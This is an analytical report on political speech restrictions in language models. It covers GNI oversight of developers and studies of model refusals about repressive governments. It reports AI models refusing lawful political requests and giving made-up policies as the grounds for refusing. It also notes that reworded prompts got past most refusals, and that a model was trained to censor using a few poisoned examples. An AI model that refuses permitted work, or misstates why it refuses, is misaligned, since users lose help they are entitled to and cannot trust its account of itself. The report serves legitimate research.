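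Google, Meta and Microsoft were among eleven companies assessed in the Global Network Initiative's 2021/22 round. The initiative's board found that the companies were making good-faith efforts and gave each one recommendations, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. That finding is little help in judging their conduct as AI developers, because the round came before Google launched Gemini and Meta released its Llama models.

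A fifth round of assessments began in 2024, with fifteen companies due to take part by 2026. The annex recommends including AI services in the assessments "where relevant", so this was the first round that could have tested how members handle demands about chatbots. In November 2026, the Global Network Initiative posted an article on insights from a 2025 public assessment report.

### Which developers belong?

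Google, Meta and Microsoft are members, and all three were due for assessment in the fifth round. Google and Meta were the only major developers of language models among the institutional members of the working group that produced the AI brief.

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Global Network Initiative's list for either of the last two assessment rounds. They could still be observers or first-year members, which are not independently assessed, but the initiative's *Membership* news from March 2024 to November 2025 doesn't mention them either. The only new company announced there was AppLogic Networks, which joined as an observer and became a full member a year later. On this evidence, most companies that specialise in building language models have not joined.

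A Chinese developer would find membership difficult because it would have to encourage its government to respect international standards and, in appropriate cases, challenge that government in courts that offer little help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have no comparable obstacle at home. Companies from countries that are not free can still be members, and one of them, the Myanmar internet provider Frontiir, was also due for assessment in the fifth round.

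A company can adopt similar commitments without joining, and Tech Policy Press noted in 2024 that Google and Anthropic had stressed the importance of human rights to their businesses. Anthropic took some of the principles it used to train early versions of Claude from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These principles influence the model's answers, but they do not commit the company to any procedure for handling government demands. OpenAI has published rules on adapting its models to individual countries, which a later section examines. xAI and DeepSeek tell users to obey local law, but those rules do not govern how the companies themselves respond to a state.

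The clearest evidence about Alibaba dates from 2022, when Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that scores technology companies on what they disclose, assessed Alibaba's voice assistant AliGenie. The programme's *F5a. Process for responding to government demands to restrict content or accounts* records "No Disclosure" on whether the company examines government demands before responding, and on whether it commits to resist overbroad ones. Alibaba released its Qwen language models later, so its policy for them could be different.

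Google's own general commitment to human rights has become less definite. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google removed the list in February 2025. The revised principles instead promise human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align its work with, among other things, those same principles of law and rights. The old list might not have covered a chatbot with a political filter, since the chatbot's main purpose is not censorship. But now that the prohibition is gone, Google's commitments as a GNI member matter more, because they specify what it should do when a government demands that it restrict speech.

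### Secrecy and sanctions

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a member has followed those steps. GNI combines the cases in its public assessment reports and makes most of them anonymous, so readers may be unable to tell which company received a demand or how it responded. GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that, in their first assessments, these companies limited even the assessors' access to some information by invoking attorney-client privilege, which protects communications with their lawyers.

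GNI's main defence of confidentiality is that companies would share less if they expected it to appear in a public report. GNI also argues in its *Assessment Reports* that confidentiality helps companies keep resisting overbroad demands. This is plausible, because a ministry that learned how a company had narrowed its last order could write the next one more tightly. But it does not explain why GNI could never name a company after a demand has expired or when the order was public, as Turkey's action against Grok was.

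Two members left over related concerns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, resigned in 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, because it no longer trusted that the companies were free to tell other members what the government required of them. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016 because it considered GNI's standards and assessments too weak.

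GNI has since changed part of the process. GNI's *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* describes how members outside the board can now join the Accountability Committee if they complete training and accept confidentiality rules. A wider range of critics can therefore question a company's record. This partly answers the complaint about rigour, but it can't solve the problem that worried the Electronic Frontier Foundation. If a government forbids a developer to reveal that it ordered a change to a model, assessors and committee members may never learn of the order.

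Critics also object that GNI can do little to a company that breaks its commitments except expel it. GNI's board can set corrective steps or place a company under special review before expelling it, but neither measure includes a fine or compensation for users. Expulsion would embarrass Google or Microsoft, but it would not affect a developer that never joined.

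## Do models already carry states' speech restrictions to users in other countries?

A country's speech restrictions can spill over to users in other countries even when no government has made a demand that a company could assess under the Global Network Initiative's procedure. Several groups tested for this spillover in 2025 and 2026 and found that many popular models are more likely to refuse when a user wants to criticise a government that punishes its critics, even if the request comes from a free country. The cause is harder to establish. The developer may have restricted the model to comply with a state's law, or the model may have learned the restriction from training data that a state censored or wrote. Or the developer may have trained the model to be cautious about contentious or risky requests in general, and requests about repressive governments look riskier than most.

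What a developer should do depends partly on what caused the restriction. A company that restricted its model to comply with a law knows about the restriction and can disclose or contest it. If the model learned the restriction from censored text, the company has to discover it first. If the restriction comes from general caution, the company can change its own policy without asking any government.

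### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board published the broadest test in July 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government in general.

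The testers used seven prompts for each target. Two asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

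In March 2026, the testers sent each request five times to ten models from six companies, in English and from an Australian internet address. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. The Board counted evasions as refusals, including when a model produced a flyer praising the leader. After people labelled a sample, software classified the responses. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate set of 390.

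On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between individual models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests) were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the odds are clearly higher for the restrictive places, but how much higher is uncertain.

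These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of requests for critical material that each model refused:

| Model | Chile, Japan, UK and US | Taiwan | Five restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47.5 | 82.5 | about two-thirds, averaged with GPT-5 mini |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 47.5 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.2 | 42.5 | about two-thirds, averaged with Claude Opus 4 |
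| GPT-5.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.6 | 25.0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The Board's breakdown for Taiwan appears to have six model names in the wrong rows. For instance, it lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan, but the Board writes that this model refused no critical material about anyone. Swapping the names of the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, as above, makes the averages for the permissive places match the rates in the text. The text gives no such rate for GPT-5 mini, so it takes the one remaining row. The "two-thirds" is also an inference from the overall figure of 34% and the rates for the other eight models.

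Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing in this category, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places. Google made both models, and both would probably have refused if it had decided to apply Thai or Chinese law worldwide. The difference more likely arose from how Google trained each model. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests for both groups of places, which looks like general caution.

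The existence of a law also doesn't predict refusals very well. Turkey enforces its law against insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five requested flyers against President Erdogan. Both refused all five against Norodom Sihamoni, the king of Cambodia. Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote four of five against the Saudi crown prince.

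Taiwan is the clearest exception to the pattern. It strongly protects free speech, but the models' refusal rate for Taiwan was the fifth highest of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused almost half of the requests about Taiwan and fewer than a tenth of those about the other permissive places. No Taiwanese law explains this, but the models may have learned from Chinese text, or from cautious post-training, to treat anything about Taiwan's government as sensitive. Each model received only about 40 of these requests, so the smaller differences between models mean little.

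### What the models gave as reasons, and what they did answer

Models justified some refusals with general policies that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdogan on the stated grounds that it made no flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote every requested flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles III. DeepSeek-V3 refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government, citing Saudi law, the safety of individuals and norms against interference in other states. That refusal could equally reflect legal compliance or caution.

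The opinion prompts produced no such gap, with models declining to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. Models also refused nearly all requests involving violence, 94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. The gap appeared when users wanted material they could use against repressive governments, not whenever those governments were the subject.

This counts against the simplest explanation based on general caution, that models avoid any sensitive country. Concern for the user's safety could still be a reason for the refusals, because handing out a flyer in Riyadh is more dangerous than reading an opinion about Saudi Arabia. Most models also refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks.

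When models did give opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, compared with 18 of 145 such answers about permissive places. As far as the models' reasoning can be trusted, concern about danger fits these answers better than sympathy for the governments.

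By contrast, all 60 of the opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's opinions about Turkey were favourable, so the model did not favour all governments that restrict speech. Either Chinese legal requirements or Chinese training data could explain the favourable opinions about China.

The Board's study shows that an Australian user would have received these refusals through developer interfaces, but not what the same user would have seen in a chat app. The testers used only a few prompts, all in English, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

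The design also cannot establish a cause, because the five restrictive places differ from the others in much more than their laws. For example, they are more dangerous for protesters, and state media have more influence over what people write about them. The flyer prompt described a protest in the country concerned, so it did not directly test one of the Board's own examples, a demonstration in Brisbane about events in China. A model might refuse to help with a protest inside the country out of concern for the protesters but still help with one abroad.

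The Board suspects that some of the differences come from weak associations in training data and that the more consistent ones come from post-training. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could result from inadequate due diligence rather than deliberate censorship. That is plausible for the American models, although the absence of a known order is not evidence that no government applied pressure.

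### Changing only the place or the activity

A researcher can find out what a model is reacting to by sending it two requests that differ in only one respect. Liu and colleagues did this in a September 2026 study. They wrote requests about 18 policies, such as pension reform and rules for public assemblies, and varied three things.

The requests varied by place, potential for collective action and the user's view of the government's policy, which was either support or opposition. The places were two Chinese cities, two cities in a foreign democracy and two invented towns. In half of the requests, the user wanted help organising other people, for instance in a petition, a strike or a sit-in. In the other half, the user wanted help with a piece of writing, such as an essay for a newspaper. As worded, all the activities were peaceful and lawful. These variations made 216 political requests.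 Another 12 requests, such as one for help organising a charity book drive for a library, had no political content and served as a check.

Only the names of the cities and the government changed between the Chinese and foreign versions. A model that is merely nervous about politics should therefore treat both alike. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each group of models refused:

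| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small open-weight: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

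Setting a request in China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The models refused requests set in invented towns at roughly the same rate as those set in foreign cities, so naming a place did not by itself cause the refusals.

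The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to help organise support for the government, compared with 23.6% of requests for pro-government opinions. For anti-government requests, the rates were 65.7% for organising and 41.7% for opinions. On average, the potential for collective action raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposition to the government raised it by 15. Research by King, Pan and Roberts (2013) similarly found that China's social media censors suppressed posts with the potential to bring people together more than posts that merely criticised the government.

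The models were less selective than the censors in that earlier research. They refused 42% of the anti-government requests that involved no organising, such as help with a critical essay. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time, so the refusals did not come from mistaking criticism for organising. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify many of the requests to organise in China. One possible cause of the refusals, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a company has a reason to refuse broadly if it faces penalties for answering too much but hardly any for answering too little.

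These results are strong evidence that general caution doesn't fully explain the Chinese models' behaviour, but caution specific to China may still play a part. The real foreign cities were all in democracies. Organising a strike is more dangerous in Wuhan than in Lyon, and a model could refuse because of that danger, not to protect the Chinese government. Requests about Riyadh or Moscow would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The pro-government requests help a little, because supporting the government is presumably safer, though an unauthorised rally in China is risky whatever its slogan.

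The effect of organising is also less certain than it first appears. Among the Chinese models, requests to organise raised refusals by 8 points when the event was apolitical and by about 19 points more when it was political. That 19-point difference could easily be chance under a strict test that treats the four models as only four independent cases.

Liu and colleagues compared how often Chinese and American models refused 58 harmful political requests and 58 matched harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. We can therefore learn little from a ranking of models by overall refusal rate about whether a state's restrictions are responsible for the refusals.

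### American models and requests about China

The American models in the same experiment provide some of the best evidence of spillover. They answered every request set in a foreign democracy and refused 22.9% of those set in China. Nearly all the refused requests were about organising. The published estimates imply that the models refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition in China, and just under a quarter of those to organise support for the government.

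Legal compliance is unlikely to be a direct cause. China effectively bans most foreign models, so American companies have little to gain there by training their models to obey its rules. Concern for the user's safety seems more likely, because the models hardly ever refused a request for an essay. Learned associations between China, protest and prohibition could also contribute.

If safety is the reason, caution has some merit. A person in Wuhan who plans a strike with a chatbot's help could go to prison, so a warning would be useful. A refusal is harder to justify, since the user may have far better information about the danger than the model has. It also withholds help from exiles and foreign supporters who face less danger, or none.

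Liu and colleagues also found that, in the Chinese models, the effect of organising was about the same when requests were in Chinese rather than English, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 18. The gap was 32 points when heavily qualified answers that gave only part of the help were also counted. Such answers made up 23% of the political responses in Chinese and 2% in English, so a tester who counted only outright refusals would miss many restricted answers in Chinese.

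The paper also tested whether software could get around refusals by rewording the requests. This test used a separate set of prompts, mostly asking for help with authoritarian abuses such as rigging elections. Rewording succeeded for 74.5% of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. These results are preliminary and do not come from requests by ordinary protesters, but they suggest that a persistent user can often get past a refusal that stops someone who asks once.

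### Chinese law or Chinese training data?

For Chinese models, the two leading explanations, state rules for AI companies and censored training text, are hard to separate because the same state is responsible for both. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, made the most direct attempt to separate them. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. Each model answered every question in 100 separate conversations.

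When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals. Some answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu then checked several rival explanations. If Chinese training data were the main cause, they reasoned, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the language made less difference than the country where the developer was based. This result also matters for spillover, because people who use a Chinese model in English meet the restriction too.

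The check does not establish the cause. A model can apply in English what it learned from Chinese text, so censorship absorbed from that text may also affect its English answers. But American developers also train on Chinese text, and their models rarely refused. Training data alone could explain so large a gap only if it differed greatly between the two countries.

The study also covered 30 less sensitive topics, which the Chinese public can discuss or on which the official view is well known. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller there, so technical weakness or a general reluctance to answer is unlikely to explain the larger gap on sensitive topics. The result is weaker evidence against the models having absorbed censorship from their training data, because China's censors also concentrate on sensitive topics, and the missing text would leave a model weakest on them.

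The timing of the rules also suggests that they may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The Chinese models released afterwards refused far more often, while the American models changed little. But this comparison relies on one early model, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

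The best evidence for legal compliance comes from what regulators and companies did. Pan and Xu cite the Chinese internet regulator's account of its 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI, in which the regulator reported that companies including 360 had improved their models' accuracy in blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content, and that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. This account and the national standard's tests for refusals leave little doubt that the law has shaped Chinese services. It is still uncertain how much of any one model's behaviour the law explains, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the regulations caused the refusals they measured.

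Separate evidence indicates that training data can carry a state's influence even when the state has given developers no order. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight and colleagues, 2026) found state-controlled media in the text used to train models. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the work, exposure to such text can make a model portray more favourably the institutions and leaders that those media promote. A developer in any country could introduce this influence into a model by collecting training text from the internet. The influence explains favourable descriptions more readily than refusals, which developers usually teach in post-training.

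Political differences between models also extend well beyond China. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positive the descriptions were. The results varied with where the model came from (Arabic countries, China, Russia or the West) and with the language of the prompt. Culture, commercial choices and the state can all cause such differences, so the differences alone are not evidence of a speech restriction.

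### A test about Taiwan's status

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tests whether models repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's parliament. In February 2026, he asked 17 models ten questions in both English and traditional Chinese, such as who governs Taiwan and whether it is a country. An answer failed if it used phrases such as "One China principle", evaded the question or did not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government.

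All six Chinese models failed the test, which required acceptable answers to all ten questions in both English and Chinese. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini scored ten in both, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored ten in English and eight in Chinese. Claude's lower score in Chinese fits the idea that Western models absorb official Chinese wording from Chinese text, but a difference of two answers is too small to establish it.

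DeepSeek Chat did worse in English, with one acceptable answer compared with five in Chinese. Ko suggests that the company may have trained it to promote the Chinese government's position abroad, but calls this speculative. DeepSeek Chat was the only one of the 17 models with a statistically significant difference between languages, and that difference comes from four questions. The paper's headline claim that 15 models showed language bias conflicts with its results. Fifteen models failed the test, but scores differed between languages for 12.

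The scoring is also a problem, because Taiwan's status is disputed internationally and an answer that neutrally set out both governments' claims could fail. The test is therefore better at finding models that repeat one side's language than at measuring censorship. The results for Qwen3 Max are more informative about censorship. Some of its answers described Taiwan as part of China, which suggests something the model had learned, and the service returned an error instead of an answer to several other questions, which suggests a filter. One product can thus combine both kinds of restriction.

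### How much is general caution?

If models avoid contentious politics everywhere, their refusals of requests about repressive governments may have little to do with those governments. A study by The Future of Free Speech (2025) gives some idea of how cautious models are. In August and September 2025, its researchers sent eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Many concerned disputes in democracies, such as reparations for slavery in the United States or the court ruling that barred Marine Le Pen from running for president of France. The user asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40.

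The six American and French models supplied every set of arguments, but several wrote only some of the posts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 58% of them, GPT-5 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85%, while Grok 4 wrote them all. Insult laws don't explain a refusal to write a post about transgender athletes. These models seem to have learned to be wary of advocacy, which could explain part of their reluctance to write protest flyers, but not why they treat a flyer against King Charles differently from one against the king of Thailand.

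Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, and only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused about five of the 24 prompts and Alibaba's Qwen3 refused six. The numbers are small, and the researchers sent each prompt only once. But restriction by subject is different from caution about a type of request, and both patterns appeared in this test.

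Models' caution can also change quickly. When The Future of Free Speech ran a smaller test in February 2024, Google's model answered 46% of the prompts and Anthropic's 36%. By 2025, the figures were 91% and 73%. The prompts were not all the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests developers can make their models much more willing to discuss politics.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

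All these researchers had to work from the models' answers. Changing one detail of a request, as Liu and colleagues did, can show that a model treats China differently from France, but not whether a compliance team, a censored newspaper or a safety instruction caused the difference. Comparing models from different countries provides even weaker evidence, because the developers differ in data, methods and commercial aims as well as in the laws they face.

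Open-weight models allow better tests, because a researcher can run them without the provider's filters. If the developer has also published the base model, the researcher can compare it with the finished one. Evasions or slanted accounts in the base model suggest that the problem came from the training data. If refusals appear only in the finished model, they suggest that post-training introduced them. The researcher still would not know whether the developer added the refusals to obey a law or to avoid trouble in general.

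A developer can answer that question about its own model because it has the instructions it gave to the people who labelled answers and the examples it used in post-training. It can also test each version with matched requests about several governments, including repressive ones about which it has received no demands. If the gap first appears after a particular round of training, the developer can examine what it changed in that round.

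## Why might a developer refuse to build a restriction into a model's weights?

A developer that accepts part of a state demand still has to decide where in its product to put the restriction. One position is that it may have to block some answers in the country concerned, but should not train the model that everyone shares to withhold them. For example, a company could obey a Turkish court by filtering answers for users in Turkey, without changing the model's weights.

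The position concerns political speech that one state restricts and others protect. A developer can hold it and still train a model to refuse instructions for making a nerve agent. Restricting those instructions would pass the three-part test almost anywhere, so a developer has good reason to want the restriction in every copy of the model.

### From proportionality to a choice of layer

Article 19 requires states to use the least intrusive measure that works, and a developer that wants to honour Principle 23 can apply the same test when it chooses between two ways of complying. Suppose a court orders a developer to stop its chatbot from repeating a particular insult to the president. If a local filter and a new round of post-training would both satisfy the court, the developer should choose the one that restricts lawful speech less.

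The harm a restriction does depends on four properties. Reach is the range of copies, products and countries it affects. Reversibility is how quickly and completely the developer can undo it, for instance after a successful appeal. Precision is how closely it matches what the state's order covers. Visibility is whether users and outside researchers can tell that it exists.

| Layer | Reach | Reversibility | Precision | Visibility |
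|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every copy, in every country | Poor: further training, or pre-training again | Low: removes lawful facts and may leave forbidden ones | Very low: outsiders must notice what is missing |
| Post-training | Every copy, in every country | Partial: more post-training, but no recall of published copies | Low: refusal can spread to nearby subjects | Low: the stated reason may be false, or the answer slanted |
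| System prompt | One product, or its version for one country | Immediate | Moderate: the model may misapply the instruction | Moderate: the company can publish it |
| Filter | One product, or its users in one country | Immediate | Variable: close for a named phrase, crude for a list of keywords | Potentially high: it can display a notice and count what it blocks |

A filter has a clear advantage over a restriction in the weights in reach and reversibility. It is more visible only if the company discloses it, because a filter can also run silently. A developer could train a model to say that a law prevents it from answering, but the model would generate that notice itself, and models sometimes cite policies that do not exist. A filter can display the same fixed notice each time it blocks something.

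### Where the refusals sit in open Chinese models

Political restrictions already exist in the weights of at least one model, DeepSeek's R1. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three other models had not treated as harmful. It reports that the censorship persists when people run R1 privately, where DeepSeek's filters don't apply. In a second test, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects.

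When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B locally, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, but Alibaba's own web chatbot was much stricter with the same model. The comparison with R1 is a little unfair, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 failed, and counting refusals also misses slanted answers. Still, the results suggest that, under the same national rules, DeepSeek put much of the restriction in the model's weights and Alibaba put much of it in the web chatbot. Someone abroad who downloaded QwQ therefore avoided most of the refusals, unlike someone who downloaded R1.

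There is evidence that the restriction in one model family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, came from post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the base version with the finished one. The researchers trained the base model to match the finished model's internal activity on ordinary requests, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. Politically sensitive questions about China ranked first. The same procedure found no such difference between the two versions of Meta's Llama 2, so it doesn't flag these questions in every model. The result cannot establish why Alibaba's post-training had this effect.

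A model can also recognise a sensitive subject without restricting its answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, distinguished politically sensitive questions internally but never refused one in English. Frank argues that models usually keep their knowledge of such subjects and learn a separate policy for expressing it.

If that were always true, removing the policy would restore the facts. Frank tested this by suppressing the internal signal associated with sensitive subjects in four models. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Knowledge and restriction seem to be entangled in this model. Frank reports that the other three models answered correctly, but the evidence for this is weak, since human reviewers rated 17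 of 32 answers accurate after the change, compared with 15 before it.

A developer also can't remove the restriction by disabling a single component. Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026) traces refusals in three small models to a component in the middle layers that starts a process many later components strengthen. But in an initial test, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 requests with that component disabled. Disabling 26 components reduced the refusals to 18. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask nor an unchangeable essence.

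### Do the restrictions survive distillation?

A restriction also reaches further if it passes to models that learn from the restricted one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Naseh and colleagues for its claim that R1's evasions do pass on, but they found little censorship when they put the 10,030 questions to six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions.

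In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found far more when they tested three of the same distilled models on 1,455 sensitive requests. The models refused 25%, 32% and 44% of the requests, in order of size, and skipped their usual written reasoning on 60% to 75%.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Cyberey and Evans drew partly on what appears to be a collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected because many of its questions were unsafe and an OpenAI model refused about 83% of them. But general caution can't be the whole explanation, since all three distilled models refused the sensitive requests more often than a set of plainly harmful ones. All three models started as versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so they may also have inherited the restriction from Qwen rather than from R1.

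Counting refusals can also miss what a model has inherited. Frank's human reviewers found no refusals among 32 Chinese-language answers from the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, but they classed 78% of the answers as propaganda.

Distillation can transmit a restriction if the training examples contain one. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores changed little. A developer that builds a restriction into a widely copied model therefore can't predict how far the restriction will spread, because that depends on which of the model's answers other people choose to train on.

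### What retraining changed and cost

The best-known attempt to undo a state's restriction by retraining is R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American search company Perplexity published in early 2025. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the aim as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's ability to reason. The company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human reviewers and AI judges.

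Removing Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1 took Perplexity considerable work. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers. It said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to those prompts was one of the biggest challenges. Perplexity has not disclosed exactly where it got the answers, so although its customers knew the source of the original restriction, they don't know the sources of the corrections.

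Independent testing supports the claim that the refusals are gone. Naseh and colleagues put 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found none of the forms of censorship they were looking for. The accuracy of its answers is more doubtful. On a sample of 600 questions, they compared its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 despite its restrictions. One AI judge found the original's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and another 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The comparison is weakened by its reliance on AI judges and by the researchers' promotion of a rival method, but it's a reason to check a retrained model's accuracy as well as its willingness to answer.

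Adding a restriction may be much easier than removing one. Thirty examples were enough to restrict one subject in a small model, while Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts on about 300 subjects to remove restrictions from R1, which has roughly 700 billion parameters, a size that Naseh and colleagues consider beyond academic budgets. The two projects differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer that expects to reverse a political restriction after an appeal should not assume that the second round of training will be as easy as the first, or that it will restore the model as it was. The restricted version may also stay in circulation, as the original R1 has.

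### Refusals that spread and restrictions that disappear from view

A court can limit an order to one named insult, but a model generalises beyond the examples it is trained on. In the Taiwan experiment, training the small model on more censored examples also led it to censor questions in ten categories the examples hadn't covered. It also more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing out its reasoning, although those answers were not necessarily wrong.

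Liu and colleagues suggest a political reason for the same loss of precision. Authoritarian governments often tolerate some criticism because they learn about local failures from it, and their officials monitor the public mood and adjust the limits. A developer can copy a list of sensitive subjects into a model but not the institutions that kept the state's own censorship selective, so the model may refuse complaints that a Chinese censor would have allowed.

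Filters can be crude too. A keyword filter that blocks a president's nickname will also block a news report about someone jailed for using it. But an engineer can find and remove the keyword that afternoon, and the filter never affects people outside the country.

Trained restrictions are also hard to detect because many do not produce refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics submitted to DeepSeek led to an error or an empty response. Most suppression was less obvious, including differences between the model's written reasoning and its final answer. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of the questions it censored and openly refused only 3%.

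The Qwen family may be moving in the same direction. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to four of its models. One from September 2024 refused one question, its successor from April 2025 refused four, and two from February 2026 refused none. But the newest models' answers received the maximum score on a five-point scale of pro-government framing, so counting only refusals would have given the misleading impression that Qwen had become freer. The trend is uncertain because the sample is tiny and a single AI judge did the scoring.

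### Laws that a filter cannot satisfy

One objection to refusing is that some states won't accept a filter instead. China's national standard covers training data and a model's unfiltered answers, so a developer that refuses to change its shared model's weights can't lawfully offer that model to the mainland public, however strict its filter.

This is a real drawback of the position, which leaves such a developer only the options of training a separate model for that market or staying out of it. But that doesn't mean the shared model has to change, because China's rules don't require a company to give Brazilian users the same weights.

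A state must prefer a less intrusive measure only if it works, so a government could add that filters are less effective than trained refusals. Ablove and colleagues did find that filters caught answers inconsistently, but the rewording test by Liu and colleagues suggests that trained refusals also let some answers through. For most political demands, effectiveness does not matter, because shielding a government from criticism is not a legitimate aim. It matters more for a narrow order against incitement to violence. A developer facing such an order could reasonably combine a filter with a system prompt for users in the affected country, and consider a separately trained version only if both failed.

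### The case against filters

Civil-liberties advocates might object that precision and reversibility also make a filter convenient for a censor. An official can have a new opposition slogan blocked within hours, faster than a developer could retrain the model. A filter can also be limited to one country, which spares the developer complaints from customers elsewhere, who might have resisted a change that affected them too.

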